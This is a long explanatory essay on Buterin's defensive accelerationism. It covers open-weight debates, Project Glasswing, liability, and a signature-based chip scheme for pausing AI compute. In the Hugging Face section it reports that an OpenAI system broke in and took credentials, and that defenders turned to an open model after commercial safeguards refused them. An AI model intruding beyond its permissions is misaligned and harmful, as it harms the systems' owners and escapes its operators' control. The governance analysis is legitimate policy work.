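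*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to AI models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but no worse with other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use.

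Filtering information about viruses out of a model makes it less useful to bioterrorists, but also to vaccine designers, who work on viral proteins, and to others preparing for the next pandemic. One answer is to publish the filtered model and let vetted laboratories use a complete one, but this brings back a central authority to do the vetting.

Filtering training data is also unlikely to work well against hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing programs, and AI developers are not going to remove the material that teaches those skills when so many of their customers want help with code.

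### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Differential access means giving defenders a powerful model before, or instead of, the general public. The largest attempt so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. In May the company explained that no one, including Anthropic, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model this good at exploiting software flaws.

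Anthropic instead offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). More than 40 other organisations got access.

After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

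Separately, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these by hand and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. But maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The figure was low partly because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic was probably missing some unannounced repairs. Anthropic conceded that it was also low because the people who write repairs were already overloaded.

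Businesses did much better at repairing their own code. In three weeks they fixed over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any customer could use. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses being able to change their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This is some support for wide access, since people who could repair the code achieved a lot with a weaker tool.

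Many defenders had to wait. The first group had few organisations from power, water and health care, where a successful attack could do some of the most harm. European regulators were also largely left out, according to CSO Online (2026), which cites Politico, while Britain's AISI could test the model. The Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source organisation, did take part from the beginning, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care organisations. That brought the total to around 200, although Anthropic itself thought hundreds of thousands would need such tools.

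Project Glasswing looks a lot like d/acc without the decentralisation. It deliberately gives defenders a lead, and Anthropic hopes the result will be "a permanent advantage for defenders", an aim that would fit in Buterin's essays. But one company chooses who gets the model, after working with the American government. Partners also had to keep their findings confidential until Anthropic relaxed the rule in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The June order against Anthropic's newer models shows that the American government can also decide which countries' defenders may use an American model.

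The repairs spread much more widely than the model does. Anyone who uses a repaired program is safer, including people who distrust Anthropic, and they stay safer if the company later withdraws the model. The project therefore doesn't make ordinary users more dependent on Anthropic, but it gives the company power over which software gets attention first. A public rule for choosing partners, or an independent body to choose them, would address part of Buterin's objection without requiring Anthropic to publish the weights.

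### How long defenders have

Differential access gives defenders a head start only until attackers can download something similar. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. Several groups have measured this gap by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. The most recent estimate is in *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

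| Who measured | When | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Through most of 2025 | Cyber security | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |

The groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened since July. The October figure is also larger than the roughly three-month gap in general ability that Raschka reported, and the cyber figure matters more to someone protecting computers.

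Six or seven months is enough for some defenders. The serious flaws Mythos Preview found took two weeks to repair on average, and the software industry usually publishes details of a flaw 90 days after somebody finds it. If a flaw is found on the first day, users have about three and a half months after publication to install the repair. That is too little time for anyone who has to replace old equipment. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June also started two months later than the first group.

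A fix can even help attackers for a while. Because Firefox is open source, its developers publish each fix in the code before the update reaches users. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The developers had already fixed the flaws, so the danger came entirely from the delay before users received the update. Shortening that delay may therefore help defenders more than holding back an open release for another month.

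The gap is also a poor guide to what comes next. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same sudden jump as Mythos Preview. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the earliest date in its forecast has now arrived. It would be a mistake to plan for a particular number of months, and safer to start with whatever takes longest to repair.

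### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts many of the world's open-weight models, so the break-in there in July 2026 is an odd test of the argument that open release helps defenders. Over a weekend, OpenAI's system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that the system had altered any public models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

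Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts noticed the intrusion. The staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, far too many to read quickly. When commercial models blocked their requests, they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which helped them do in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. They ran it on the company's own machines, so none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

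This is good evidence for private use, and it suggests that defenders don't always need the best model. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the leading closed models but good enough to read logs. Publishing a model like that fits Buterin's stated position on open weights, which supports spreading existing abilities more clearly than creating new ones.

The case is weaker evidence for publishing frontier models. The closed companies' safeguards failed by blocking the requests, and better safeguards could fix part of that problem. Anthropic already had a programme that lifts certain restrictions for verified security professionals, although a company would have to join before an attack to benefit much. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

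Hugging Face was also an unusually well-prepared victim, with its own computing equipment and a staff of AI experts. In the comments under its account of the breach, one reader asked whether small organisations could do the same without an expensive server, and another replied that four desktop AI machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Many companies could afford that, but a small charity or a rural clinic would still need somebody who knew how to use the machines.

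Delangue argues more broadly that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their methods in a week. Delangue is right that one good defence can protect many people, but only once they have installed it.

Restricting open weights would not have prevented the break-in, but keeping the attacking model closed made someone accountable. OpenAI ran the models itself, so it could recognise its own system and come forward. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on private machines, the victim might never have found out who attacked it.

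## How advocates of open and decentralised AI received it

People in cryptocurrency received Buterin's essay most warmly, and soon began using the name d/acc for their own projects. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc better known as Beff Jezos, disputed the idea that anyone should steer technology, and debated Buterin about it in 2026. Many developers and users of open models neither took up d/acc nor argued against it, and continued to defend openness for the sake of security, competition or national leadership.

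### A new name for Ethereum's politics

Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, ran a column on the essay the week it appeared. The columnist approved of Buterin's opposition to any small group, such as OpenAI's board, controlling technological progress, and of his doubt that free markets produce progress on their own. The columnist described d/acc as a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism that already defined the Ethereum community.

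The columnist was also glad that Buterin "gives short shrift" to the idea of destructive AI. This misreads Buterin, who headed one part of the essay "Existential risk is a big deal". The columnist welcomed his case for decentralisation but left out much of his reason for wanting defence.

Buterin encouraged the connection with cryptocurrency. In his 2025 essay, he calls d/acc an extension of crypto's values, such as decentralisation and resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology. He also thinks crypto communities are good places to try out defences that only work for groups, because their members meet in person and do risky things together. Crypto and d/acc also share some technology. Ethereum's developers want mathematical proofs that their code does what they intended, since a bug in a digital wallet can cost its owner everything, and similar proofs would help protect other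 computers from a hostile AI.

Others took up the name to discuss it. The d/acc research group's *Introduction* proposes a "critical d/acc" that deconstructs the idea's categories, on the theory that open criticism will strengthen its central insights. The hosts of the podcast In The Clouds devoted their first episode to Buterin's essay.

### The d/acc day at Devcon

The largest d/acc gathering took place in Bangkok in November 2024, at Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists four organisers: Buterin, Vincent Weisser, and two people identified only as Tim and Juan. Weisser runs Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models on computers in many locations instead of in one large data centre. The advertised speakers included Jay Baxter of Community Notes, the founder of the prediction market Polymarket, and Emad Mostaque, who used to run the company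 behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion.

Decentralised AI had its own theme in the programme, alongside others such as pandemic prevention and physical resilience. When Buterin described the day two months later, he listed biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology, but not decentralised AI. He may just have been abbreviating, but he complains in the same essay that enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence.

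Buterin, Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado closed the day with a 31-minute panel, according to Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Hanson and Dourado are economists with a strong interest in growth. Buterin had counted Hanson among the more positive respondents to Andreessen's manifesto, and Dourado had commented on a draft of Buterin's first essay. Neither Hanson nor Dourado belonged to the movement to slow AI down, so the panel was better placed to discuss how to accelerate than whether to do so.

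Buterin judged the day a success because people from very different fields seemed to enjoy hearing about each other's work. He contrasted it with the long operas he had to sit through at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate. He is not a neutral judge of his own event, and everyone there had a ticket to an Ethereum conference. Still, it is unusual for vaccine researchers and cryptographers to take an interest in each other's work, and no other framework of this kind seems to have drawn such a mixed crowd.

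Popularity also makes the label easier to borrow, as Buterin found with people who call themselves d/acc but focus on "OFFENSE". The "d" has four meanings, so people can choose the one they like. Training a model on computers scattered around the world makes it harder for one company or government to stop, but by Buterin's definition the result is d/acc only if it also helps defenders more than attackers. Distributed training does not naturally tend to produce such a model.

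### Verdon's case against steering

Verdon has admitted that e/acc began partly as a joke, but it attracted influential people. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen, Garry Tan (president of the start-up investor Y Combinator) and Jim O'Neill (a science investor and former American official) among them. Some supporters added "e/acc" to their names online. According to Fortune (2023), Verdon and others in the movement hold that pushing technology forward almost regardless of the consequences is the only ethical course. In the Bankless podcast episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), Verdon argued that people who fear AI are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

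Verdon debated Buterin on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of a16z, Andreessen's investment firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describes their disagreement as being over whether people can steer acceleration at all. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation or technical restriction can concentrate it. Buterin argues that a single company or state controlling the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as a country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

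Both men say they want power spread out, but they disagree about whether competition will do it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly said that the difference between e/acc and its critics comes down to whether one believes that markets naturally push technology towards good ends. The commenter added that Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, and does not want it to, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

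Verdon trusts markets, and on Lex Fridman's podcast he defended billionaires by comparing their wealth to "proof-of-stake voting". In proof of stake, which Ethereum and some other networks use to confirm transactions, people who put up more money have more influence. Buterin helped design Ethereum's version, but he does not want to run everything that way, and his quadratic funding deliberately gives rich donors less influence.

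Buterin's main reply to the market argument is that many markets are natural monopolies, where one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several can. AI may be one of them, in which case the unrestricted competition Verdon favours would end with one winner, which is the outcome he fears. Buterin's example of solar panels also suggests that the development of technology can be steered.

The events of 2026 support Verdon on one point, that competition spreads power. Chinese companies with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic came within months of them and published the results. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a researcher who used to build open models at AI2 says the Chinese companies were open mainly because they had to give models away to win users, attention and feedback. But Beijing also had to permit this openness, and could stop permitting it. Competition has also spread the ability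 to attack computer networks, and Verdon's argument has no obvious remedy for that.

The claim that nobody can steer technology is in tension with the claim that regulators are a grave threat to it. If technology follows its own course whatever people do, regulation should not matter much. Verdon could reply that regulators can do damage even if they can't steer, just as a passenger who grabs the wheel can crash a car. That seems a fair reply for badly designed rules, but it doesn't work against a prize for better air filters, or most of the other things Buterin wants, because they don't forcibly interfere with development.

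### SB-1047

The California bill SB-1047 was the first serious test of Buterin's position on regulating open models. Many open-source advocates called it a threat to open source, but he did not. Their worry was understandable, because the bill would have made developers liable for harm if they took too little care, and a company that publishes weights cannot monitor how people use them or shut them down.

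The bill's $100 million threshold reassured Buterin. The bill also covered people who adapted such a model, but only if they spent over $10 million on fine-tuning, far more than a university or hobbyist would. But he criticised the bill as "overfitted" to the technology of the day. Besides DeepSeek's $6 million model, he pointed to OpenAI's o1, which had moved some of the cost from training to running the model because it spends much longer on each question. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

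The $6 million covered only the computing for DeepSeek's final training run, not the earlier research. But that is roughly the cost the bill would have counted, so Buterin's criticism holds.

Buterin both defended and criticised the bill because it did not cover cheap models. This reassured anyone who wanted to publish one, but it also meant the bill would miss a dangerous model that happened to be cheap. His criticism points towards a better law, based on what a model can do. Buterin was right about the bill, but that law would be harder to reconcile with open release. It would cover strong open models however little they cost, so open-source advocates would have a much better case for calling it a threat.

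### The Kimi K3 argument

By July 2026 open models had become strong enough to start a different argument. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 mid-month and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. Three days after the launch, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

On 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former AI adviser to President Trump, posted six observations about the model. A software developer's post, onusoz (2026), reproduces them. The most troublesome for accelerationists was his claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI. Ball was surprised that self-described accelerationists liked such models.

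Ball had set out the economics in June, in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. A new model earns high margins only for the short time it is among the best, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so a company has to recover most of its costs in that period. Ball was complaining that the American government was shortening the period by delaying releases. A free model that arrives a few months behind the leaders also shortens it. Investors who expect smaller profits will then fund fewer data centres, and the next generation of models will come later.

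Ball suspected that accelerationists liked open weights because nobody can govern them. He compared accelerationists to the hill people of Zomia, one of Buterin's examples, whom James C. Scott describes in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Ball thought it was "not a bad strategy", but he disliked where it might lead. He argued that if nobody can make money from the best models, the state will end up paying for them, which he called "full AI communism". He said that when he was in government, accelerationists had lobbied him for a publicly funded data centre costing at least $10 billion, so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away.

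This is a harder version of the problem of who pays for defence, since Buterin's funding methods have never funded anything on this scale. Kimi K3 is a partial answer to Ball, since Moonshot, a private company, trained it with a small fraction of the American companies' money. But Moonshot was catching up, which the Interconnects writer thinks is cheaper than inventing the next advance. It is unclear who would pay for that advance if every leading company earned too little to do so.

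Many replies to Ball ignored the economics. The developer who reproduced his post replied sarcastically that nothing speeds up progress like "crony capitalist cartels", and nothing slows it like the open sharing of science. Others objected to Ball's guess that the Trump administration would create vague legal risks to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. David Sacks, who had been Trump's first AI and cryptocurrency chief, said it was completely unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Ball replied that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous. In his original post, he judged that models like Kimi K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for anyone to notice yet.

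A week after Ball's post, Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and he reads it as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open models. The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them makes this worse. Buterin has made much the same argument about relying on a few powerful institutions, but he worries about any single country or company getting too far ahead, while the letter's title appeals to American leadership.

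OpenAI signed late, after rumours that it would not, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Latent Space (2026). Companies' decisions mostly matched their commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both can profit from open models that other people develop, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion, and that everyone involved sometimes seems to keep it shallow on purpose.

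### Two kinds of speed

The Interconnects writer thinks Ball is right about investment and that the result is good for society. In this view, strong open models will take profits from the leading companies, which will slow the arrival of the most transformative AI. They will also speed up the use of AI across the economy by making it cheaper and letting ordinary businesses adapt models to their own work. That process takes much longer than selling subscriptions to programmers, but it may eventually matter more. Meanwhile, society gets more time to deal with new capabilities, and no single company controls the technology.

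The same writer does not want the best model to be open. They think Anthropic would have done little harm by publishing Claude Mythos in July, but that stronger models will be riskier and that it is much safer for closed models to stay several months ahead. They also warn that if closed models get too far ahead, being able to customise an open one may not be worth much.

"Acceleration" usually covers both how fast the best AI improves and how fast everyone else gets to use it, but this argument separates them. E/acc supporters want both to be fast, while Buterin wants superintelligence to come later. If Ball is right, open weights slow progress in the most advanced AI, as Buterin wants, and get tools to defenders sooner. The label "decelerationist" is therefore damaging to e/acc but acceptable to d/acc supporters. But the name "defensive accelerationism" fits less well, since it now covers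 a policy that its critics and some of its supporters agree would slow the most advanced AI.

Slower investment would also harm defence. Mythos Preview, the strongest tool defenders have had for finding software flaws, came from one of the companies whose profits open models threaten. Cheap competition could make those companies more reckless. A company with only a few months to earn back its costs loses a lot of money for each week it spends on safety tests, and will want to start on the next model immediately. Open weights might therefore reduce total spending on AI while making the leading companies hurry more. Ball and the Interconnects writer both predict a slowdown without estimating its size, so it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

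Buterin has since gone beyond accepting a slowdown as a side effect. Francis (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that in November 2026 he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. AI-related cryptocurrency tokens had fallen 29.7% in 30 days, about three times as much as Bitcoin. There is no reason to think Buterin caused the fall. But many decentralised-AI projects fund their work by selling such tokens, so some of the people most likely to call themselves d/acc stand to lose money from the slowdown he supports.

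## The demand to slow down, and Buterin's answer

Many AI safety advocates wanted a slower race towards the most powerful AI, and most accelerationists resisted this. Buterin's first essay included no plan for slowing the race, but safety advocates mostly welcomed it anyway. It probably helped that he had shown a draft to people on both sides, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Sriram Krishnan, then an investor at Andreessen's firm.

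Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted excerpts from the essay there. He agreed with much of it but had mixed feelings about trying to create movements and ideologies like this. That worry seems reasonable, since nobody controls who joins a movement. Buterin found this when people focused on offence took up the name d/acc.

Readers in the comments had more specific doubts. One suspected that AI naturally works against defence, decentralisation and democracy, so people pushing the other way might fail. Training an AI to manipulate people is fairly simple, but training one to protect them from it seems much harder. Copies of a single AI can also cooperate very easily, which could let one company run a much larger share of the economy. Another reader noted that smog, acid rain and the ozone hole, Buterin's examples of problems people had solved, had all existed for years before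 anyone dealt with them. If the first superintelligent AI is dangerous enough, nobody will get the chance to build a better version.

Rob Wiblin was more receptive. Interviewing Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at around 10% or slightly higher, and called this almost the most inconvenient number to have. He said that if the risk were one in a thousand, the benefits of fast AI would far outweigh it, and if it were one in two, carrying on would be crazy, but at around 10% it is hard to say. D/acc appeals to people in this position because better vaccines are worth having whatever the risk from AI, but it does not help them decide whether to slow AI down.

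Wiblin also thought the debate was narrow, because nearly everyone involved eventually wants the same technologies and disagrees mainly about the order. Buterin was less sure. An AI one step short of the dangerous kind would be worth trillions of dollars, so stopping people from building it would probably take something close to a world government. He expected people to fight for control of that government and turn it against other technologies, such as genetically enhancing human intelligence, which he supports. He also thought people who ask for a delay need to explain what the delay is for.

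In 2025 another LessWrong user doubted that d/acc could last, because it depends on people choosing to build only defensive, decentralising technology and on others approving of them for it. Those habits would have to long outlast Buterin and all his current followers. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted that way, but the user was unsure that people in 2200 would still follow d/acc if their incentives made it difficult, and would rather leave future generations good incentives than a good culture. Nielsen similarly complained that Buterin appeals to developers' values when the problem is their incentives. However, many safety advocates expected the crisis within a few years, long before any culture could erode.

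### Too little time to build defences

Buterin wrote in his 2025 essay that the most compelling argument against d/acc had come from the safety community. According to this argument, people could concentrate on building all the good things he had listed if strong AI were half a century away. But AGI may be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that, so people also have to slow down the bad things by passing strong regulations that may upset powerful people.

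Buterin had already given some evidence for this. He told Wiblin that many defensive measures still weren't happening, even though they would need no authoritarianism and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. Governments that neglect cheap and popular measures for years are unlikely to finish the expensive ones in three.

Buterin accepted the criticism and admitted that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing down the bad, beyond "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". His first essay raised the idea of banning research on extremely advanced AI, but only as a question about what the public might prefer.

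In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls what was missing "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists it as one of three things that developers of advanced AI need, along with progress on safety and the ability to judge how risky a step is. Clean air and secure software are not among the three, but they limit the damage when those fail.

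Buterin's view of how soon AI could cause a disaster has changed more than once. In 2024 he thought AI had improved less in the past year than in the year before, and that a disaster within five years had become less likely. In January 2025 he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the danger potentially five years away. By November 2026, when he disagreed with Alexander about Plan C, he was weighing the view that AI is for now "only" as important as the industrial revolution against the view that superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He did not fully commit to either, but noted that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

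Buterin worried that regulation tends to fit the technology of the day, which was his complaint about SB-1047. He also worried that governments normally exempt their own militaries from safety rules, because he thinks a military will most likely be responsible if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe. He therefore looked for rules that would not go out of date quickly and would be hard to write exemptions into.

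### Who pays for the damage

Buterin's first answer is liability, which lets people sue for harm an AI causes. It works well for new technology because courts look at the damage, so legislators do not have to guess how future models will work. It does not solve the military problem, since armies often cannot be sued.

Liability could fall on an AI's users, the deployers who offer it as a service, the developers who build it, or the owners of equipment it takes over. Buterin favors user liability because the user decides what the AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage will want an AI that keeps responding to their instructions, which he calls a "mecha suit" and prefers to an independent new form of life. Some users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but he replies that the average customer of an AI developer is not, so developers would still want to sell products that don't get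 their customers sued.

For example, suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model under a false name, trains away its refusals and runs it on a home computer. The model takes over a hospital's servers and uses them to attack the local water company. A city has no safe water for a week, and the damage comes to $500 million.

The user is clearly to blame, but nobody knows who the user is. Even if the police arrested someone, an ordinary person could pay only a tiny part of the bill.

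There is no deployer, because the user ran the model without anyone's help. A site such as Hugging Face may have hosted the file, but that differs from offering the AI as a service. If courts treated hosts as deployers, hosting sites would probably stop carrying powerful open models.

The developer may have plenty of money, but if liability depends on whether it took enough care, it has a good defence, because it trained the model to refuse requests like this one and the user undid that training. If developers are liable regardless of care, they are responsible for what strangers do with the model for as long as any copy exists, even though they cannot monitor or stop them. Few companies would publish weights on those terms. A university couldn't afford to pay, and a foreign company might ignore the court.

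That leaves the hospital, which is easy to find and has some money. Buterin wants to make owners of hijacked equipment liable partly because they are more certain to have resources than an anonymous user. But the hospital is also a victim, and it cannot pay $500 million.

The limit on what the hospital can pay also weakens its reason to prevent the attack. Suppose its old servers create a one in a thousand chance of this disaster each year, and securing them would cost $100,000 a year. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so the work is worth doing. But if the hospital would go bankrupt after paying $10 million, its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it will probably keep the old servers. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars, because an insurer covering the whole amount would charge more for unsafe servers, but the hospital would be paying for a danger that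 somebody else's published model had increased.

The city could at least sue the company that ran a closed model, but with an open-weight model it may find nobody who is both responsible and able to pay. Buterin knows that deployer and developer liability work less well for open models, but he thinks the problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. He was right about the most powerful models, but the attacker in this example does not need one. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has published, could already attack small, weakly defended networks when government testers gave it a way in.

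Buterin also describes liability as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they have to use some of it, perhaps 20%, for the public's purposes. A company that runs its own model would have to watch for criminals, while a developer that had published its weights would have much less responsibility. This protects open release, but it also gives a company worried about lawsuits a reason to release a dangerous model and then say that it no longer controls it.

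Liability also works badly against the worst outcomes. No company could pay for a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, and there might be no courts left to make it pay. Owner liability has less of this problem because it can do most of its good beforehand, by getting people to secure their machines against any AI, whoever made it. It therefore fits d/acc best. Buterin thinks liability could encourage information defence too, and mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising. But he doesn't want it everywhere, because small inventors should be able to work without fear of lawsuits.

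### How the soft pause would work

If Buterin were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability, he would choose the soft pause. Its purpose is to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. In the version he describes in most detail, the pause would work like this:

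1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware, the kind that fills data centres. They leave it out of laptops and other consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish digital signatures, codes that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The chip checks for all three signatures. If they are there, the machine can run for another week. If one is missing, the machine stops.
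4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies cannot keep one data centre running without letting all the others run too.
5. In an emergency, the bodies stop signing, and within about a week all the machines with the chip go quiet.

Buterin suggests that the chip could also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. That would stop the bodies from secretly giving signatures to a favoured company.

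Until an emergency, the scheme would burden developers very little. It also targets hardware, because computing power has mattered through several generations of AI while training methods keep changing. Buterin argues that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, Buterin replied that people should build the pause button rather than slow AI development immediately. Less than a year later, he also backed slowing the race to build data centres.

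Since the machines need all three signatures, any one of the bodies can stop them. In an emergency, the first body to see the danger can therefore act without persuading the others. But a hacker or government that gained control of one body could also shut down AI services that hospitals and banks depend on. Accepting any two signatures would prevent this, but two bodies could then keep the machines running while the third tried to stop them.

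### What the pause would miss

Machines that people built before the scheme began have no chip to stop them. Suppose that from some date every new machine has one, and that the world's AI computing power doubles every d months. After t months, the largest share of computing power that a pause could stop is:

share = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

If computing power doubles every year, it would take about 40 months before a pause could stop 90% of it, and about 80 months before it could stop 99%. If computing power doubles every six months, the figures are 20 and 40 months. Old machines wearing out would shorten these times, but the months count only from when countries have agreed on the scheme and manufacturers have designed the chip. Anyone who expects superintelligence in three years would need this work to start almost at once. Countries could also require owners to register their existing machines, which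 Buterin mentions as another way to carry out a pause.

Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now, and he calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". Researchers would keep working during the pause. If they reduced the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in available computing power in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. Progress would probably be slower than this because they need computing power for their experiments, but they could use whatever they discovered when the pause ended.

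The pause would make military exemptions harder than an ordinary law would. A law ordering data centres to shut down could easily excuse the army, but the signatures work for every machine or for none, so it is hard to excuse anyone. However, a country that makes its own AI hardware could supply its army with machines that don't have the chip. The random inspections Buterin proposes would catch this only if they included secret military sites, which governments might refuse to allow.

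The signatures are also secure only if AI cannot break their cryptography, which has looked less certain since the announcements of December 2026. Anyone who could forge all three signatures could keep their own machines running through a pause.

### A global off switch and the distrust of power

A critic quoted by Coinlive strongly opposed both the plan and d/acc as a whole, calling it naive to suggest cutting computing power this much without military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI was difficult to some extent. That is true, but enforcement is a particular problem for d/acc, because somebody would have to pressure a large country that refused to install the chips, and Buterin wants technology that makes such coercion less necessary.

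Buterin had also told Wiblin that once a lever for stopping technology exists, many people will try to seize it for their own purposes. The soft pause is such a lever, but it is less dangerous than most because the three bodies can only stop the machines for everybody, so they cannot keep powerful AI for themselves while denying it to others. In the same interview, he suggested testing any plan for a world authority by imagining that a major government, chosen at random, ran it. A bad government that controlled one of the signatures could do great economic damage, but it could not use the signature to gain an advantage over others.

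Buterin also differs here from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to accept limits on its computers. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. He would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate.

His protection against the scheme spreading to other uses is weaker. He expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to stop governments from extending it to consumer devices. But most phones and laptops are online all day, so their owners would hardly notice. The chips would reach some homes anyway, because hobbyists buy old data-centre machines once they become cheap.

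### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Buterin's lock would stop data centres from helping such a network, but it would not stop the home computers in it.

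In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He proposes a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, and would let the government block dangerous training. His plan would slow development all the time, while Buterin's would take effect only in an emergency and then stop nearly everything. Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

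Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China because the American lead is much shorter than that.

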